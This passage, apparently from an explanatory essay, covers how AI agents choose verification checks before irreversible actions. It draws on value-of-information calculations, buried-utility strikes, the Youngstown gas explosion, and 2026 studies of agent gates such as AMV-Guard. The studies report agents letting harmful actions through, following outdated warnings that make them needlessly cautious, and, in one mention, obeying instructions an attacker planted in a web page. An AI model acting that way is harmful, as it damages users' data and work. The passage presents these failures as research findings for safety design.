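Always checking was slightly safer than calculating, with 12 harmful cases out of 190 against 15, but it cost more than twice as much and left far more work unfinished. In the phone simulator, always checking was less safe, letting harmful actions through in 23.67% of cases, while the calculating gate let none through. The always-check rule required checks but did not require judging whether their results were good enough to justify acting.

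Calculation also did well in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where language models decided whether to ask a user another question. The tests compared the value-of-information formula with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the tests didn't include a rare and enormous loss, the case that most worries supporters of rules. In the test that varied the stakes, a correct medical diagnosis was worth only ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

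Critics add that people evade rules that seem pointless. The excavation data fit this complaint, since many damages happen when crews dig without giving notice or before potholing. Supporters of rules can answer that a crew unwilling to make a phone call is unlikely to do an honest calculation. Software can also enforce some rules. Railway waits 48 hours before making a deletion final, regardless of how risky the agent thinks it is.

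Whether a rule requiring checks is worthwhile depends on how the cost of an unnecessary check compares with the cost of skipping a needed one. On a street where the true chance of a main is 0.1%, scanning wastes about $600, including the cost of false alarms. On a street where it is 5%, skipping the scan raises the expected loss by about $3,900. If an agent can't tell these streets apart and is inclined to skip every scan, requiring it to scan lowers the average loss when more than about one in seven of the streets has the 5% risk.

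When an irreversible action could cause a large loss, it is sensible to work out in advance, when nobody is in a hurry, which checks are worthwhile, and to make those the minimum requirement. The agent can use its own estimates to add checks or to decline the action, but not to skip a required check. The requirement can vary by site, as in Sinha and colleagues' decision matrix, which sets the level of survey according to the complexity of the buried lines. If the potential loss is small or the action is easily reversed, the agent can use its own estimates to decide whether to check, or just act.

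The rule "always expose the line" doesn't help with an unmarked main like the one in Lexington, so the rule for the trench would have to cover the whole route, including the stretches where the map is blank.

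## Choosing what to check when not everything can be checked

The value of information shows whether checking a single premise is worthwhile, but an agent often has several doubtful premises and can check only some of them. For example, an agent about to delete an old storage volume may be unsure whether the volume serves only the test system, whether anyone wants the data and whether the backup works, yet have time for only two queries. If it picks the wrong two, it could delete data that the third query would have saved.

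### Why a ranked list of premises isn't enough

A simple method is to multiply each premise's chance of being false by the resulting loss, then check the premises from highest to lowest. This ranking ignores whether a premise can be checked, whether one check covers several premises, and how long each check takes. Listing the services attached to a volume takes a second, while asking every colleague whether they want the data could take a week. A quick check of a moderate risk may therefore be worth doing before a slow check of a larger one.

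Some checks are also useful only in pairs. Suppose that deleting the volume is safe only if no service uses it and no colleague wants the data, and that each of these premises independently has a 10% chance of being false. A wrong deletion costs $50,000, and keeping the volume costs $2,000. If the agent confirms only that no service uses the volume, deleting it still has an expected loss of $5,000, so the agent keeps it anyway. The same happens if it asks only the colleagues, so neither check is worth anything by itself. If the agent runs both checks and both are perfect, it can safely delete the volume in 81% of cases and keep it in the rest, which cuts the expected loss from $2,000 to $380, not counting the cost of the checks.

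### Stopping, or checking and deciding again

The full calculation treats every check as a step after which the agent decides again:

V(b) = min { S(b), min over checks q of [ price of q + average over results of V(b after the result) ] }

Here b stands for the agent's current beliefs, and S(b) is the expected loss if it stops checking now and takes the better of acting and declining. V(b) is the lowest expected loss it can reach by any plan, including plans in which it chooses the second check based on the result of the first. The recursion ends when the agent runs out of checks or money.

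Robotics researchers call a more general version of this problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A robot looking for a cup can't see the whole kitchen, so it keeps probabilities for where the cup might be and chooses between reaching for it and moving to get a better view. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) describes tasks for language-model agents in the same terms. The formula above is a simpler case because it assumes that nothing changes the world in the meantime, including the checks themselves. In the robot's case, a check can change things, since driving across the room for a better view also moves the robot away from the table.

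Solving the recursion exactly requires considering every order of checks and every possible result, so software usually approximates it. A one-step calculation assumes the agent must stop after the next check, while a two-step calculation allows one more check after that.

The street trench shows how much this can matter. With a strike costing $2 million, a single $500 scan was not worth buying, and the agent did best to postpone for $4,000. Even after a clear result, digging would have had an expected loss of about $5,500. The one-step value of the scan, after paying for it, is therefore minus $500. But if the agent can scan again after a clear result, and the two scans make independent errors, the outcome is different:

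| Results | Probability | Decision | Share of the expected cost, with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the first scan | 0.095 | Postpone | $427.50 |
| Clear, then an alarm | 0.0475 | Postpone | $237.50 |
| Clear twice | 0.8575 | Dig, with an expected loss of $292 | $1,107.50 |

The total is $1,772.50, so the two-step value is $2,227.50.

A one-step calculation can also lead to the wrong first check. If the $1,200 pothole is also available, a one-step planner starts with it because it has a positive value by itself. With at most two checks, the best plan that starts with the pothole costs about $2,150, about $370 more than scanning twice.

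Wang and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the number of checks when planning one step ahead, and with the square of that number when planning two. Ten checks with two possible results each would take roughly 20 evaluations for one step and 400 for two. A computer can do either easily, but the probabilities and losses used in the evaluations are much harder to get.

### What agents check when they choose for themselves

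A language model can also choose what to check without any such calculation. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) tested how well this works when one of the agent's memories is stale.

The agent manages growth for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories, each linked to an archived source. One reports that discounts attracted customers but hurt renewals, and warns against using them again. On day 76, the agent may ask for the sources of two memories. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent must choose one of five actions without checking anything else. In half of the runs, a new analysis on day 68 has withdrawn the warning. The memory itself is unchanged in those runs, but an agent that asks for its source also receives the new analysis.

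The main experiment ran 1,800 times with six models, three from Anthropic's Claude family and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The models asked for the source of the warning in 20.1% of runs, less often than the 33% expected from picking two memories at random. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory and left the good news, the models asked for that memory's source in 66.9% of runs.

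When the warning was out of date and the agents chose both checks themselves, they followed it in 116 of 150 runs (77%). Nakayashiki then reassigned one of the two checks so that the archive always returned the source of the warning. Correct decisions, meaning those the current record approved, rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models could use the source to decide correctly, but most did not ask for it when they chose both checks. Those that asked decided correctly in 32 of 32 runs, and the others in 2 of 118.

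The result held up in several repetitions:

| Experiment | Correct with the agent's own checks | Correct with one check reassigned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Choosing a supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 |
| Choosing a supplier, deadline corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |
| Main scenario, conditions interleaved | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 80.7 |
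| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 |

The first version of the supplier scenario mistakenly set a contract deadline three days away, even though the supplier needed six weeks to start. Of the 20 agents that saw the warning withdrawn and still refused to switch, 17 cited the deadline.

The reassigned record also arrived unrequested and at the top of the list, which might have drawn more of the agents' attention to it. To test this, Nakayashiki delivered a different record in the same way. Correct decisions rose by only 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 15.3, so the presentation explains little of the gain.

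Among the ten additional models, the gain ranged from 12 points for Grok 4.6, which usually requested the right source without help, to 100 points for two models that never did. Claude Sonnet 5 also varied between experiments, missing the source in 24% of runs in the main experiment and 64% in the interleaved one, and Nakayashiki could not determine why.

The neglect disappeared when checks were plentiful:

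| Checks allowed, out of six | Agents asked for the warning's source | Random choice | Gain from assigning one check to it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 |

The agents evidently ranked the warning below two or three other memories but above the rest. An agent that has hundreds of memories and can check only a few of them is in the situation shown in the first two rows.

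Following an outdated warning made these agents too cautious, and the usual result was a missed opportunity. The opposite error, relying on a record that omits a danger, is closer to the trench case. When the memory left out a warning that was still in force, agents using their own checks chose the discount in 32 of 150 cases. No agent chose it when the archive always returned the source.

### Whether the agents were seeking confirmation

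The agents may have looked for support for what they already planned to do. Nakayashiki notes that the results fit the "positive test strategy" psychologists have described in people, who tend to test an idea by looking for cases where it should hold. In one condition, 94% of the agents asked for the source of a memory that supported simpler onboarding, a plan that suited the situation on day 76. None of the agents that saw the outdated warning initially planned a discount.

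A September follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), supports the link to plans. The agent read descriptions of two plans, one of them marked as active. Changing the single character that identified the active plan shifted the choice of check by 78 points, and by 82 points in a repetition.

But the agents may also have skipped the warning because it looked settled. A memory with a result, a drawback and a clear instruction seems complete, while one with only good news seems to need checking. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because removing the warning also makes the discount more attractive. Nakayashiki leaves the cause open.

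The choice may even have been reasonable on day 76. If no agent intended to offer a discount, checking the warning would have changed the agent's plan only if somebody had withdrawn the warning, and the agent had no sign of that. An error in the onboarding memory would have affected the plan directly. Whether checking such warnings is worthwhile on average depends on how often they lapse, which the study doesn't measure.

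The agents ran into trouble when the situation changed on day 79 and they had no checks left. They couldn't save a check for later in the experiment, but an agent in real use often can. If its plan may change before an irreversible step, it makes sense to keep enough time or money to check the premises of the action it finally chooses.

The scenario is also artificial in ways that affect the numbers. Nakayashiki wrote the six memories and the withdrawal, and the archive always gave a complete and correct answer to one request. The 77% is therefore the failure rate once a warning is outdated, and it doesn't measure how often warnings become outdated in practice. All the repetitions come from the same author, and most use the same story.

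### Steering the checks with a date or a sentence

Nakayashiki tested whether it helps to show agents which memories have newer sources by adding the date of the latest source to every memory. Three of the six memories had a newer source, but two of those sources only confirmed the memory. The share of agents that asked about the warning fell from 19.3% to 15.3%. The 95% interval for the change ran from −11.3 to 3.3 points, so the dates may have done slight harm, had no effect, or helped a little. More agents asked about another memory with a newer source, but that source changed nothing. The instructions said that the archive would return the original record, which may have weakened the effect of the dates.

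A one-sentence rule to prefer checking memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the possible actions worked much better. Three of the six memories in this version fit that description, and one of the three was outdated. With two checks, the share of agents that checked the outdated one rose from 10.0% to 99.7%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. This matched the gain from reassigning a check. A rule of similar form that favored the oldest memories had no effect when agents had one check.

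This rule identifies limits that matter to the decision, but not which of them are outdated. An agent that followed it and picked two of the three limits at random would have checked the outdated one in two-thirds of runs. With only one check, agents chose the outdated limit in 43.7% of runs, compared with 33% by chance. The rate ranged from 12% for one model to 96% for another. The outdated limit also happened to concern the most tempting action. An agent with 40 current prohibitions and one that is outdated would need an additional way to choose which to check.

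How well instructions like this work also depends heavily on their wording. In the September follow-up, Nakayashiki put a note in the memory store about which memory to check first. One version gave the memory's identifier, and the other described it as a record that could overturn a plan the agent wasn't pursuing. Six models checked the right memory 35 points more often with the description than with the identifier. In nine other models the advantage was only 7.2 points, with an interval that reached zero.

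Claude Opus 5 followed the description in 40 of 40 runs and the identifier in none. When the note gave the description followed by the identifier in parentheses, Opus 5 checked the right memory in only 2 of 40 runs, and in none of 40 when Nakayashiki repeated the test. The GPT-5.6 models followed both versions. In another test, the description made Opus 5 more likely to base its decision on the current record but made Claude Fable 5.1 less likely to. Anyone who relies on such a sentence should test its exact wording on the model in use, and again after changing models. If the designer already knows which check is essential, it's safer to have the software run it.

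### Scoring beliefs before each step

*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, June 2026) introduced EnvProbe, which uses a score to choose what an agent checks. Before each step, EnvProbe gives every stored belief four numbers between 0 and 1, for its importance to the task, how closely the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and the model's reported uncertainty about it. It then adds up each belief's numbers. If the highest total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent looks up the true value of that belief and plans again.

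They tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the absolute results are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at fixed intervals. In two worlds of rooms, paths and movable objects, 34.1% were correct, compared with 30.3% with fixed-interval checks.

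Removing one part of the score at a time showed which parts helped in the tool world. The share of beliefs that were correct at the end was 27.1% without importance and 31.0% without dependency. Removing the age of the belief made less difference, leaving 40.5% correct. Removing the model's stated uncertainty raised the share to 48.8%, so the model's doubts were a poor guide to its errors. Song and Cai also prove that there is a limit to how many false beliefs a method can find if it checks only doubtful ones. If an agent is confident about six of its ten false beliefs, such a method can find at most the other four.

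More accurate beliefs did not mean more finished work. The version without stated uncertainty completed only 8.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for the full score. Each check uses a step that could have gone to the task. In their analysis, the chance of success is at most:

(chance that an action is effective) × (steps left for actions) / (effective actions needed)

Suppose an agent has 20 steps, needs 10 effective actions, and on average at most half of its actions are effective. If it uses 8 steps for checks, its chance of success can't exceed 60%, unless the checks make its remaining actions more effective.

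In the tool world, where the accuracy gain was largest, the scoring program counted none of EnvProbe's checks as correcting a false belief. Song and Cai attribute this to the program's limitations, so the source of the gain is unclear. In the other two worlds, one comparison gives 38.7% for agents that never checked, higher than for EnvProbe. The study is reasonable evidence that an agent should consider what its next action depends on, but weaker evidence that choosing checks by EnvProbe's score is better than not checking.

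### Giving the model the probabilities

Ding and colleagues left the choice of checks to the model but supplied the probabilities. Their simplest test was a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could guess immediately or look inside boxes first, and each look multiplied the prize by a factor such as 0.8. Their reference rule was to guess the most likely box if its probability was above the factor, and otherwise to look inside it.

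Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the rule in 23% of games when it didn't know the probabilities and in 94% when it did. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it followed the rule in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities. The average prize is a better measure than agreement with the rule, because the rule isn't always the best strategy. With three equally likely boxes and a factor of 0.4, for example, guessing at once wins 0.33 on average, compared with 0.27 for looking first. Giving the model the probabilities raised its average prize from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the 0.649 earned by always following the rule.

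Nobody can play this game well without the probabilities, so the improvement shows only that the model can use them. Two more realistic tests used separate methods to estimate the probabilities. In one, the model could answer factual questions from memory or retrieve a document first for a penalty. Giving it a corrected estimate of its own accuracy raised its average score from 0.283 to 0.293.

In the other test, the model had to write code that read a data file in an unknown format. It could test details of the format first or just run the code, and a small program estimated the likely format from the file's name. A model trained without those estimates always tested first, however large the penalty for testing was. With the estimates, the trained model varied its behavior with the penalty, and its score rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

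These gains are small, and all three tests score a wrong answer as zero. A mistake therefore loses nothing beyond the prize for a right answer, so the results don't show how the method would perform when an action can destroy something.

### How AMV-Guard chooses its checks

AMV-Guard, the gate that Wang and colleagues built, makes this calculation in software instead of leaving it to the model. Actions that change nothing go straight through. For any other proposed action, it works as follows:

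1. It lists the action's premises, estimates how likely each one is to be false, and finds out which checks cover which premises.
2. If a required premise is at least 95% likely to be false, it returns the evidence to the agent, which can make a new plan.
3. If the truth of a premise is unknown and no check exists for it, or if two checks of a required premise conflict and nothing settles the matter, it declines.
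4. Otherwise it calculates the one-step value of every check that it can afford and that is right more than half the time. It runs the most valuable check if the value is positive.
5. If no check has a positive one-step value, it tries the two-step calculation.
6. If that finds nothing either, it stops. It allows the action if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of serious harm is at most 5%, and otherwise declines.

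After each check, the gate updates its probabilities and goes back to the second step.

On the cases that the researchers used for tuning, the gate allowed all of the safe actions with the two-step calculation but only 17.0% without it. Without the calculation, the gate rarely found a single check worth running, so it declined instead. The calculation raised the average amount of checking from 0.06 to 1.21, counting a simple check as 1. Neither version let a harmful action through.

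The main test used ToolSandbox, the phone simulator from the earlier sections. The researchers stored facts in the agent's memory, secretly changed some of them in the simulator, and let the agent propose an action. They used these measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Gate harm | Share of cases in which the agent's first proposal was harmful and the gate let it run |
| Safe-proceed recall | Share of safe first proposals that the gate let run, with or without checks |
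| Coverage | Share of cases in which the agent carried out an approved action, including one from a new plan |
| Raw harm | Share of all runs in which any action did harm, including when the agent misunderstood the request |

A gate has to be judged on both harm and coverage, because one that declined every action would do no harm but would be useless. The results below are averages over three runs of 640 cases. Gate harm and coverage exclude 40 cases in each run where the agent had proposed the wrong kind of action from the start.

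| Policy | Gate harm | Coverage | Cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Scoring adapted from Song and Cai | 49.0% | 87.0% | 2.02 | 74.5% |
| Method adapted from Ding and colleagues | 63.6% | 96.9% | 0.12 | 67.7% |
| Static plan | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

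AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than those of the static plan, which uses the same probabilities and prices but doesn't choose again after seeing a result. Choosing again lets the agent skip checks that no longer matter. If the first check shows that a phone number is wrong, for example, the agent gains nothing by checking whether the phone has a signal.

The researchers planted so many errors in memory that two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, which helps explain why coverage was only 44%. AMV-Guard let every safe proposal through, and the other approved actions came from new plans. In 32% of cases the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in 24% the gate declined. Coverage would probably be higher with fewer errors in memory.

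No gate harm occurred in the 600 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, even if the cases were independent. Many were variants of the same scenario, so the uncertainty is larger. Raw harm was 7.0%, because a gate that checks the facts behind an action can't correct an agent that misunderstood what the user wanted. The simulator also counts only the kinds of harm its designers included.

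Choosing again after each result didn't always save money. In a separate set of 2,000 harder cases, the gate, using only one-step calculations, safely completed 81.5%, compared with 77.4% for the static plan, but its checks cost slightly more. An exact planner did about as well as the gate and spent a third less on checks. It used several checks in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for the gate, presumably because it found sequences of cheap checks that the one-step calculation missed.

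Wang and colleagues repeated the phone test with two other language models. AMV-Guard cut the cost of checks by 42% and 59% compared with the static plan, again with no gate harm. But with one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, coverage also fell from 45.3% to 39.6%, and completed tasks fell from 74.8% to 70.2%.

The evidence is weaker outside the phone simulator. In AppWorld, AMV-Guard cut the cost by 21.3% compared with the static plan, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%) and let through 15.8% of the harmful proposals. With only 100 tasks, the results are too uncertain to show which is better. The researchers had also combined everything an action needed into one premise with one check, so AppWorld tested whether the gate checks at the right times, but not whether it can choose among several checks.

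## Making a check that can reveal the error

An agent can pick the right premise to check and still learn nothing, because some checks give the same result whether the premise is true or false. How much a result should change the agent's mind depends on two probabilities:

odds that the premise is false, after the result = odds before × P(result if the premise is false) / P(result if the premise is true)

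The trench agent's scan comes out clear on 5% of streets with a main and 95% of streets without one, so a clear result divides the odds of a main by 19. If the agent rereads its map instead, it will find the same blank whether or not there is a main, so the odds don't change.

### The Youngstown explosion

On May 28, 2024, a four-person crew was clearing scrap from a basement under the sidewalk at the Realty Building, which housed a bank and 22 apartments in Youngstown, Ohio. One worker sawed into an old steel gas pipe that his supervisor had told him was "dead", according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas–Fueled Building Explosion* (2025). Partway through the cut, he heard loud whistling and felt gas blowing into his face. The crew got out, called 911, pulled the fire alarm and warned the bank's staff. The building exploded about five minutes after the alarm, killing a bank employee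 and sending nine other people to the hospital.

A September 2015 entry in the gas company's records listed the valve at the curb as closed and the pipe as disconnected from the main, but investigators found the valve open and the pipe still connected. A work crew would normally have documented such a job, but a customer relations employee had entered this one by hand, and the company, now called Enbridge Gas Ohio, could find no paperwork behind it. Business Journal Daily reports from the investigation's documents that an employee who removed the pipe's meter in 2008 left instructions to turn off the gas at the curb, but there is no record of a work order to do so.

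The crew's employer, GreenHeart, told investigators that the pipe looked old and rusty and had no meter. But a live pipe would have looked the same, since the gas company had removed the meter and left the gas on. There was no yellow paint on the pavement above it either. A locator had marked other gas lines there in January and again in May, but missed this pipe both times because the gas company's maps left it out.

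The NTSB's report describes no test of the pipe before the cut. GreenHeart didn't ask Enbridge about the pipe, but the NTSB notes that the inaccurate records might have kept Enbridge from answering correctly. A look at the curb valve would have contradicted the record, and digging down to the main would have shown that nobody had cut the pipe.

Enbridge later dug up 10 lines that its records listed as abandoned around the same time, and two still contained gas under pressure. Ten lines are too few to give a reliable error rate. Among 5,951 other supposedly abandoned lines with inconsistent or unconfirmed records, the company found 79 active ones, or 1.3%. Some of the errors may share a cause, because state officials thought one group of lines had become "abandoned" during a computer data cleanup. Enbridge's crews must now expose a pipe and confirm that it is cut and capped before they complete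 the work order.

### Two scans of the same street

Repeating a check helps only if the second check can catch the first one's mistakes. In the street trench, one clear scan lowers the chance of a main from 5% to 0.28%. If a second scan is also clear and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance becomes:

0.05 × 0.05² / (0.05 × 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.95²) = 0.000125 / 0.8575 = 0.015%

Scanning twice was the best plan for a $2 million strike only because the two scans' errors were independent. If the second scan always repeats the first one's result, a clear first scan guarantees a clear second one whether or not there is a main, so the chance of a main stays at 0.28%. Digging then still has an expected loss of about $5,500, so the agent should postpone for $4,000, and the money it spent on scanning is wasted.

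Real instruments usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the scanner misses 5% of mains overall, including the 1% of all mains that give no signal and so always scan as clear, and that its other errors are independent. Two clear scans then leave a risk of about 0.06%, four times the figure for fully independent errors. Further scans with the same instrument can't bring the risk below about 0.05%, the share of streets with a main it can't detect.

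A check can also repeat the record's error. Suppose the surveyor missed a plastic main 12 years ago because the survey instrument detected only metal. Another scan with that kind of instrument will miss it too, so a clear result is no evidence against a plastic main. If the map is instead out of date because the gas company laid a metal main after the survey, the same kind of instrument could find that main. An agent that doesn't know which kind of error to expect should choose an instrument that works on a different principle from the one used to make the record.

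### What the instruments find underground

An electromagnetic locator detects the magnetic field around a line that carries an electric current. In passive mode it relies on current already in the line, while in active mode the operator uses a transmitter to put a signal into the line. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records reflections from objects whose electrical properties differ from the soil's, so it can detect plastic as well as metal.

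For the Federal Highway Administration, Reiter, Napoli and colleagues (2023), in *Availability, Feasibility, and Reliability of Available Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE) Technologies*, tested these instruments in boxes of soil up to six feet deep and then over water and sewer pipes in three Virginia neighborhoods:

| Instrument | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Locator, passive mode | Found none of the buried targets in the boxes, not even steel or copper pipes | The line must carry a current |
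| Locator, active mode | Found the copper pipe and every steel pipe down to six feet | The signal has to get into the line, which must conduct electricity or have a tracer wire |
| Radar in the boxes | Found metal pipes at depths of four to six feet, but never the concrete pipe or fiber optic cable | Small plastic pipes disappeared from view sooner, especially in fine-grained soil |
| Two-frequency radar in the neighborhoods | Found 10 of 15 targets at 3–4 feet and 4 of 12 at 7–9.5 feet | Depth, especially with plastic pipes |

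The active mode's good result is of limited use to the trench agent. Reiter and colleagues say that connecting the transmitter directly to the line is far more reliable than inducing a signal without contact, but nobody can connect a transmitter to a main they don't know exists.

The neighborhood results may understate or overstate the radar's accuracy, because the team scored it against documented pipe positions without digging to confirm them. A pipe that the radar "missed" may have been somewhere else, and a reflection in the right place may have come from another object. The researchers also knew roughly where to look and pushed the radar straight across the pipes, which a crew searching unmapped ground can't do.

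Comparing survey results with exposed lines avoids the first problem. *3D Buried Utility Location* (Dou, Wei and colleagues, 2016) compared survey data from a British site with 12 trial pits about a meter deep. Three sets of radar data together found 60.7% of the utilities. *Ground penetrating radar at work* (ter Huurne, Olde Scholtenhuis and Dorée, 2024) pairs radar images from 125 real surveys in the Netherlands with what construction crews found when they dug a trench at each site. Although the same highly skilled operator took part in every survey, in some of them radar alone couldn't meet the crew's needs and had to be combined with trenches.

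These results suggest that the invented 95% detection rate is optimistic. If the scan finds only 60.7% of mains and still raises false alarms on 5% of empty stretches, a clear result lowers the chance of a main from 5% to only 2.1%. The agent should then postpone even after a clear scan if a strike would cost more than about $190,000. With the original scan, that threshold was about $1.45 million. The British figure covers all kinds of utilities, so the detection rate for a large gas main could be higher.

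Radar can also detect a line without showing what it is. Gao and Hu (2026), in *Ground Penetrating Radar for Subsurface Utility Detection*, explain that clutter and overlapping reflections make it hard to match a signal to a particular pipe, and that most automated methods detect the typical curved reflection without identifying the utility that caused it. An agent could therefore mistake a gas main's reflection for that of a water pipe on its map.

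Combining instruments can help because they fail under different conditions. Dou and colleagues note that radar works better on tarmac than on grass, where the soil may be wetter, while vibration sensors work better on grass. Passive magnetic sensing can find a thin live cable that radar misses. But neither method is likely to find a deep plastic pipe, so detecting nothing with both is only weak evidence that no such pipe is there.

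A pothole next to a locate mark can confirm that the line is where the paint shows it, but potholing is a poor way to search unmarked ground. If a main crosses a 40-meter trench route at an unknown point, a pothole half a meter wide has about a 1% chance of exposing it. Reaching the 99% reliability in the trench example would require digging up the whole route to at least the depth of the trench.

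HSE's *Electricity*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells crews to use a locator before the work and repeatedly during it. This makes sense because each layer of soil the crew removes brings the locator closer to whatever lies below.

### Testing the tester

A faulty instrument often gives the same reading as a safe situation. Electricians deal with this by testing a live source, then the circuit they want to work on, then the live source again:

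| Step | Expected reading | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Test a source known to be live | Voltage | The tester was already broken or on the wrong setting |
| Test the circuit to be worked on | No voltage | The circuit is live, provided the tester works |
| Test the live source again | Voltage | The tester failed in between, for example because a fuse blew or a lead came loose |

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 supposedly dead circuits are live, and that one tester in 50 is broken and always shows no voltage. If electricians skipped the first and last steps, which check the tester, they would on average declare one live circuit dead. They would discover the broken tester if they followed all three steps. The sequence doesn't help if they test the wrong circuit or miss one of its conductors, and somebody could still switch the power on afterwards.

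Reiter and colleagues ran a similar check on their locator. When passive mode found nothing, they injected a signal into the metal pipes, and the locator found the pipes. This showed that the receiver worked, but not that passive mode could have found those pipes. A useful test has to resemble the real task, so the trench agent should scan a known gas main of similar material and depth, in similar soil, before and after scanning the blank stretch. Even that doesn't show that the scanner would detect every kind of main.

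The sequence also works for database queries. An agent that asks which services use a storage volume may get an empty list because there are none, or because its credentials don't let it see them. It can first run the query on a volume it knows is in use, then on the one it wants to delete, then on the first one again. If the query also returns an empty list for the volume known to be in use, the agent has learned nothing about the other one.

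### Checking a live system

Asking a second language model to review a deletion is a weak check if that model sees only the first agent's notes. Querying the live configuration is better because the answer can contradict the notes. However, some systems answer from a cache of earlier answers or from a replica, a copy of the database that may lag behind. The agent should find out where the answer comes from and, if possible, query the system that will carry out the deletion.

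The query also has to use the exact identifier that will go into the command, because a lookup by name may find a different volume. The agent can then compare the name, environment, size and creation date with what it expects. To find out whether the test system uses that volume, the agent could save a small file with a random name through the test system and see whether the file appears on the volume. Even if it does, another system could also be using the volume.

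An agent can check whether a write worked by reading the data back. This matters most when the next action relies on the write, such as deleting the original after making a backup. A message that the backup job succeeded may mean only that the program finished. Enbridge's system had a similar weakness. According to Business Journal Daily, completing a work order automatically changed a line's status to "abandoned".

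Reading back can miss errors for the same reason a repeated scan can. If the backup program skips files it can't open, and the agent also uses it to list the original files, both lists will leave out the same files and match. It is safer to count the files with a different tool, restore the backup to an empty volume and try to run the application from there.

### Checks that do harm

Some checks can cause the damage they are supposed to prevent. *Exploring the Barriers of Ground Penetrating Radar Adoption* (ter Huurne and Coenen, 2024) notes that digging a trial trench to find utilities can cause a strike. HSE's *Underground cables* warns that a sharp tool can cut a cable and a heavy machine can crush one. Suppose digging the trench agent's $1,200 pothole has a 1 in 200 chance of doing $20,000 of damage to a cable. The expected damage is $100, so the agent should treat the pothole as costing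 $1,300. The pothole may still be worth that much, but digging it by hand or vacuum would be safer than using the excavator.

Software checks can do damage too. The Prisma comparison, for example, emptied a production database. A large query can slow down a busy database, and a test restore can overwrite current data if the agent sends it to the wrong place. Before running a check, the agent should find out whether it changes anything, as it would before any other action.

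### When reading removes an option

A well-known theorem says that free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off on average. Zhang, in *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), traces it to David Blackwell's work in 1953 and Howard's in 1966. In symbols:

average over results of (value of the best action after each result) ≥ value of the best action chosen without the information

As in the argument for keeping an option open, the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. But this assumes that the action they would have taken anyway is still available and has the same consequences. If looking changes either, the theorem no longer applies. For example, opening a message can send a read receipt, so the sender knows somebody has seen it, and some laboratory tests use up the only sample. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker uses the information well, and an agent fails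 to do this if it obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a web page.

Zhang tested whether language models notice when reading a record removes an option. The models played through short stories in which they could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, reading only gave information. Under the other, whatever a model had read in a record stayed true, so the model could no longer make a change that contradicted that record.

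In one story, a troupe can perform a dragon dance only if the dragon's head was on its van and the troupe goes to the right gate. Somebody loads the head 30% of the time, but the model can go back and load it. The model should read the notice that names the gate, but it should not look at a photo that shows whether the head stayed behind. There is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still on its stand, in which case the model can no longer load it. Looking at the photo first therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

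Thirty of the 60 stories contained such a trap. Each model played each of them 12 times per condition:

| Model | Read the trap | Success | Read the trap when notes stated what each record would lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 45% | 81% |

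The best possible strategy succeeded in 91% of these games. GPT-4o mini, an older model, also had trouble producing valid actions. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless, so the stories themselves weren't too hard for them.

These three models also seem to have understood the rule. After reading a trap that blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make it. Sonnet tried in 39% of such cases, but only when no plan could still succeed, and it nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail. In one game, Haiku correctly worked out that acting immediately would succeed about 60% of the time and that an unfavorable photo would make success impossible. It read the photo anyway, which cut its chance of success to 30%.

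Avoiding all records would not have solved the problem. In another 15 stories, where the models needed one particular record, a strategy of never reading records succeeded only 50% of the time. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read the necessary record in 89–99% of those games, but Luna and Sonnet also read a harmful one in about a quarter of them.

A general reminder worked best when Zhang put it next to every record. Adding one sentence to the rules to warn that reading could make some changes impossible cut these three models' trap reads by a third to a half. Putting the same reminder under each record, without marking which one was dangerous, reduced them to 1–6%. Zhang suggests that warnings in the descriptions of an agent's tools might work better than one general instruction, but didn't test this, and cites another benchmark in which such hints had no measurable effect.

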